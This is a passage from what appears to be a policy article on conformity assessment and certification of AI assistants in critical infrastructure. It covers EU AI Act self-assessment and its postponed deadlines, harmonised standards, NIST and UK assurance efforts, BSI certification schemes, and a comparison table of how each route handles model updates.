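| Accuracy | An appropriate level, which the provider declares in the instructions | Share of workable suggestions, separately for outages |
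| Robustness | Resilience to errors and faults, for example through backups | Tests with drifting and missing readings |
| Cybersecurity | Resistance to attempts to change the system's use, outputs or performance | Attacks on the complete system |
| Human oversight | People can understand its limits, resist overreliance, override it and stop it | How often dispatchers keep a correct judgement against wrong advice |

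None of these requirements sets a numerical threshold. One vendor could interpret an "appropriate" level of accuracy as one harmful suggestion in 1,000 requests, and another as one in 100,000.

Under Article 43 of the Act, providers of AI systems for critical infrastructure carry out the conformity assessment themselves by internal control, without an outside body. The provider checks that its quality management system meets the Act, that its technical documentation shows the system meets the requirements, and that the design process and the plan for monitoring in use match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the system. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor.

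The legislators said they wanted to limit the role of outside assessors, at least at first, because those assessors had too little experience with AI outside regulated products. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to critical infrastructure. Until it does, a vendor that wants to sell its assistant also decides whether the evidence is good enough, which is what worries critics of safety cases. Authorities can demand the documentation, and providers must report serious incidents, including serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. However, both safeguards are likely to work mainly after something has gone wrong.

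Of the other two examples, collision avoidance falls under aviation law, and the sepsis alarm is likely to count as a medical device. Under the AI Act as adopted, an outside body would usually assess such software for compliance with the Act and medical device law together.

### Later dates and missing standards

The requirements do not apply yet. An amendment, the AI Omnibus, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III (Biometric Update, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

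The delay has a lasting effect because the Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. A grid assistant sold in November 2027 could therefore run for years without a conformity assessment under the Act.

A main reason for the delay was the lack of harmonised standards, which translate the Act's general requirements into technical ones. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were due to deliver them by April 2025 but missed the deadline. In October 2025 they opened a draft on quality management for comment and changed their procedures to save time, aiming to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

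A finished standard gains legal effect only when the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. The standards will help with methods and documentation, but they probably won't set pass thresholds. They have to cover recruitment software as well as power grids, so they can hardly state how many harmful switching suggestions are acceptable. Grid operators and their regulators would have to agree on that number.

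### Voluntary routes in the United States and Britain

NIST is planning a version of its AI risk management framework, called a profile, for operators of critical infrastructure. The April 2026 concept note by Sheh and Stanley gives no publication date for the profile. It is meant to help operators choose risk management practices and tell their suppliers what they need. That could help a water company that buys an AI component and does not know what evidence to ask for. The profile will be voluntary, though, and the note describes no procedure for checking whether an operator has followed it.

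The British government is trying to build a market for independent assessors. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in AI assurance, worth about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. Companies that assess other people's systems are a relatively small part of that market. The government sees assurance partly as a source of growth, and projects £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption disappear. Market growth is a poor measure of success, because an assessor that approves every system could also sell many assessments.

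By December 2026, work on the roadmap had produced a consortium on the assessors' profession, and the National Physical Laboratory had opened a centre for AI measurement. In *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, techUK, the British technology industry's trade association, asks the government to map where critical infrastructure uses AI and who is responsible for it. This is a sensible first step, since regulators can't set priorities for systems they don't know about. techUK also argues that purchasing is a good time for checks, because most operators buy AI instead of building it. It wants existing sector regulators, not a general AI law, to deal with AI in infrastructure.

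### What a certificate attests

A certificate is evidence only for what its issuer checked, and two certificates for the same product can cover entirely different things. If the vendor of a grid assistant is certified to ISO/IEC 42001, for example, an auditor has found that the company manages its AI work in an orderly way, with defined responsibilities and regular reviews. The auditor did not have to test the assistant, so the certificate does not show whether its suggestions are safe.

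The British Standards Institution (BSI) announced three more specific schemes in October 2026. One uses NIST's framework and the standard ISO/IEC 23894 to examine how a company controls the risks of a particular AI product. The company receives a certificate and a technical report, but these do not replace an assessment that the law requires. Another scheme tests finished language-model applications for properties such as correct and consistent answers. The result describes performance on those tests, so an operator still has to judge how closely they resemble its own use.

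The third scheme follows the AI Act's procedure for biometric systems. BSI is not yet a notified body (an assessor that a government has designated for this purpose), so for now the scheme only helps companies prepare. Its German competitor DEKRA is accredited for the same kinds of system but has not announced designation under the Act either. Accreditation means that a national body has checked the assessor's competence. This is a good reason to prefer one assessor to another, but it provides no evidence about the products the assessor examines.

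Biometric Update suggests that buyers ask what the assessor examined, against which requirements, who the assessor is and what others will recognise the certificate for. Buyers could also ask which conditions the assessment covered. For example, TÜV SÜD's audit of Waymo's remote assistance may have correctly assessed the programme's procedures and training without providing evidence of how staff would cope with the San Francisco power cut.

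### The routes compared

| Route | Who judges | Main evidence | Binding? | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA special condition | EASA | Learning assurance records, tests, safety assessment | Yes, for the applicant | The developer analyses the change and repeats the affected steps |
| FAA project agreement | FAA | Evidence agreed for one project | Yes, for that project | First approvals are for models that do not change in use |
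| EU AI Act, critical infrastructure | The provider | Technical documentation, quality management system | Yes, from 2 December 2027 | New assessment after a "substantial modification" |
| UL 4600 | The authors, then an independent reviewer | Safety case, indicators from use | Only if a law or contract requires it | The authors revise the safety case |
| NIST profile (planned) | The operator | Risk management practices | No | No details yet |
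| UK third-party assurance | A company that the client chooses | Depends on the contract | No | techUK calls for continuous monitoring |
| Management system certificate | A certification company | Audit of the organisation | Only if a buyer requires it | Usually a yearly audit, whatever the number of updates |

The largest practical differences are in the last column. A vendor that retrains its assistant every month releases 12 versions between two yearly audits, and the auditor may not examine any of them. Under the AI Act, a change counts as substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the first assessment and it affects compliance, or if it alters the intended purpose. The provider makes this judgement too, at least initially. It could describe monthly retraining in its first assessment and then release new versions without another assessment.

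EASA is stricter. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, even when a developer only moves an unchanged network to a different computer, it has to analyze which objectives it must meet again. This is appropriate for an aircraft, where a network may stay the same for years. But a hospital has to adapt a sepsis alarm to new treatments, and the same rule could keep an outdated model in use while a better one waits for approval.

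Until the law resolves this, a grid operator can use its purchase contract to require the vendor to rerun an agreed set of tests before each release, state which claims in the safety case the update affects, and keep the previous version ready for use. The operator should keep some test cases secret, because a vendor that knows them all can retrain the assistant until it passes.
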